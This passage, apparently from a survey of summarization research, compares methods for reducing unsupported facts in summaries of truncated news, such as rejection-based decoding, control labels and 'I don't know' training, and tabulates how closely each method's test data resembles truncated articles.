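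Meng Cao and colleagues use the rejection probabilities to avoid this. As the model writes, it keeps several candidate summaries and lowers the score of any that contain words it would have rejected. It never prints the rejection symbol. For the Manchester article, it wrote that details of the centre "have been revealed" and did not mention money. People compared 150 pairs of summaries and judged this model's more faithful in 39.3% of cases and the ordinary model's in 23.3%. ROUGE-1 dropped from 45.1 to 43.4. The method needs several candidates, and with only one it was hardly better than BART.

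Labels are a simpler way to control what the model writes. *Controlled Hallucinations* proposed labelling each training example by how much of the reference's wording appears in the source. The user then gives the trained model the label for the best-supported summaries. When Adams and colleagues tried this on the hospital notes, the rate of unsupported terms fell only from 36.8% to 36.5%.

A model could also report that a fact is missing. Kang, Wallace and colleagues' experiment with "I don't know" labels suggests how to train this, since the labels worked only when they matched what the model didn't know. Truncation makes such labels easier to produce because researchers have the text they removed. They could train the model on the same cluster twice, first with the full articles and a reference summary stating that two workers died, then with the cut articles and a reference that omits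 the death toll or notes that the available text doesn't give one. Training on both versions would teach the model to look for the toll before deciding what to write.

Too many such notes would make a summary tedious, and a model might add them even when the fact is present. A test should therefore count the supported facts the model leaves out as well as the unsupported ones it invents.

### How close the tests are to truncated news

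| Remedy | Main test material | What the source lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding articles separately | Multi-News | The ends of articles, but only in the longest clusters |
| Filtering by name | XSum and other news datasets | In XSum, the opening sentence |
| Rewriting references | Hospital notes | Many of the facts in the discharge summary |
| Pairing by section | Academic articles | Other sections, which the model read separately |
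| Loss truncation | Gigaword headlines | Everything after the first sentence |
| Rejection and MUFASSA | XSum | The opening sentence |

The Gigaword test is the closest to heavily truncated news, but a headline needs only one main fact. XSum articles lack their most informative sentence, whereas truncated Multi-News articles lack their least prominent paragraphs. A method that recognises when a name in an XSum summary is missing from the source may not recognise when a secondary detail is missing from the sources of a ten-sentence, multi-article summary. The XSum and Gigaword models were also tested on incomplete sources, so their results concern guessing at missing text, not whether a habit of inventing learned in training carries over to complete sources.
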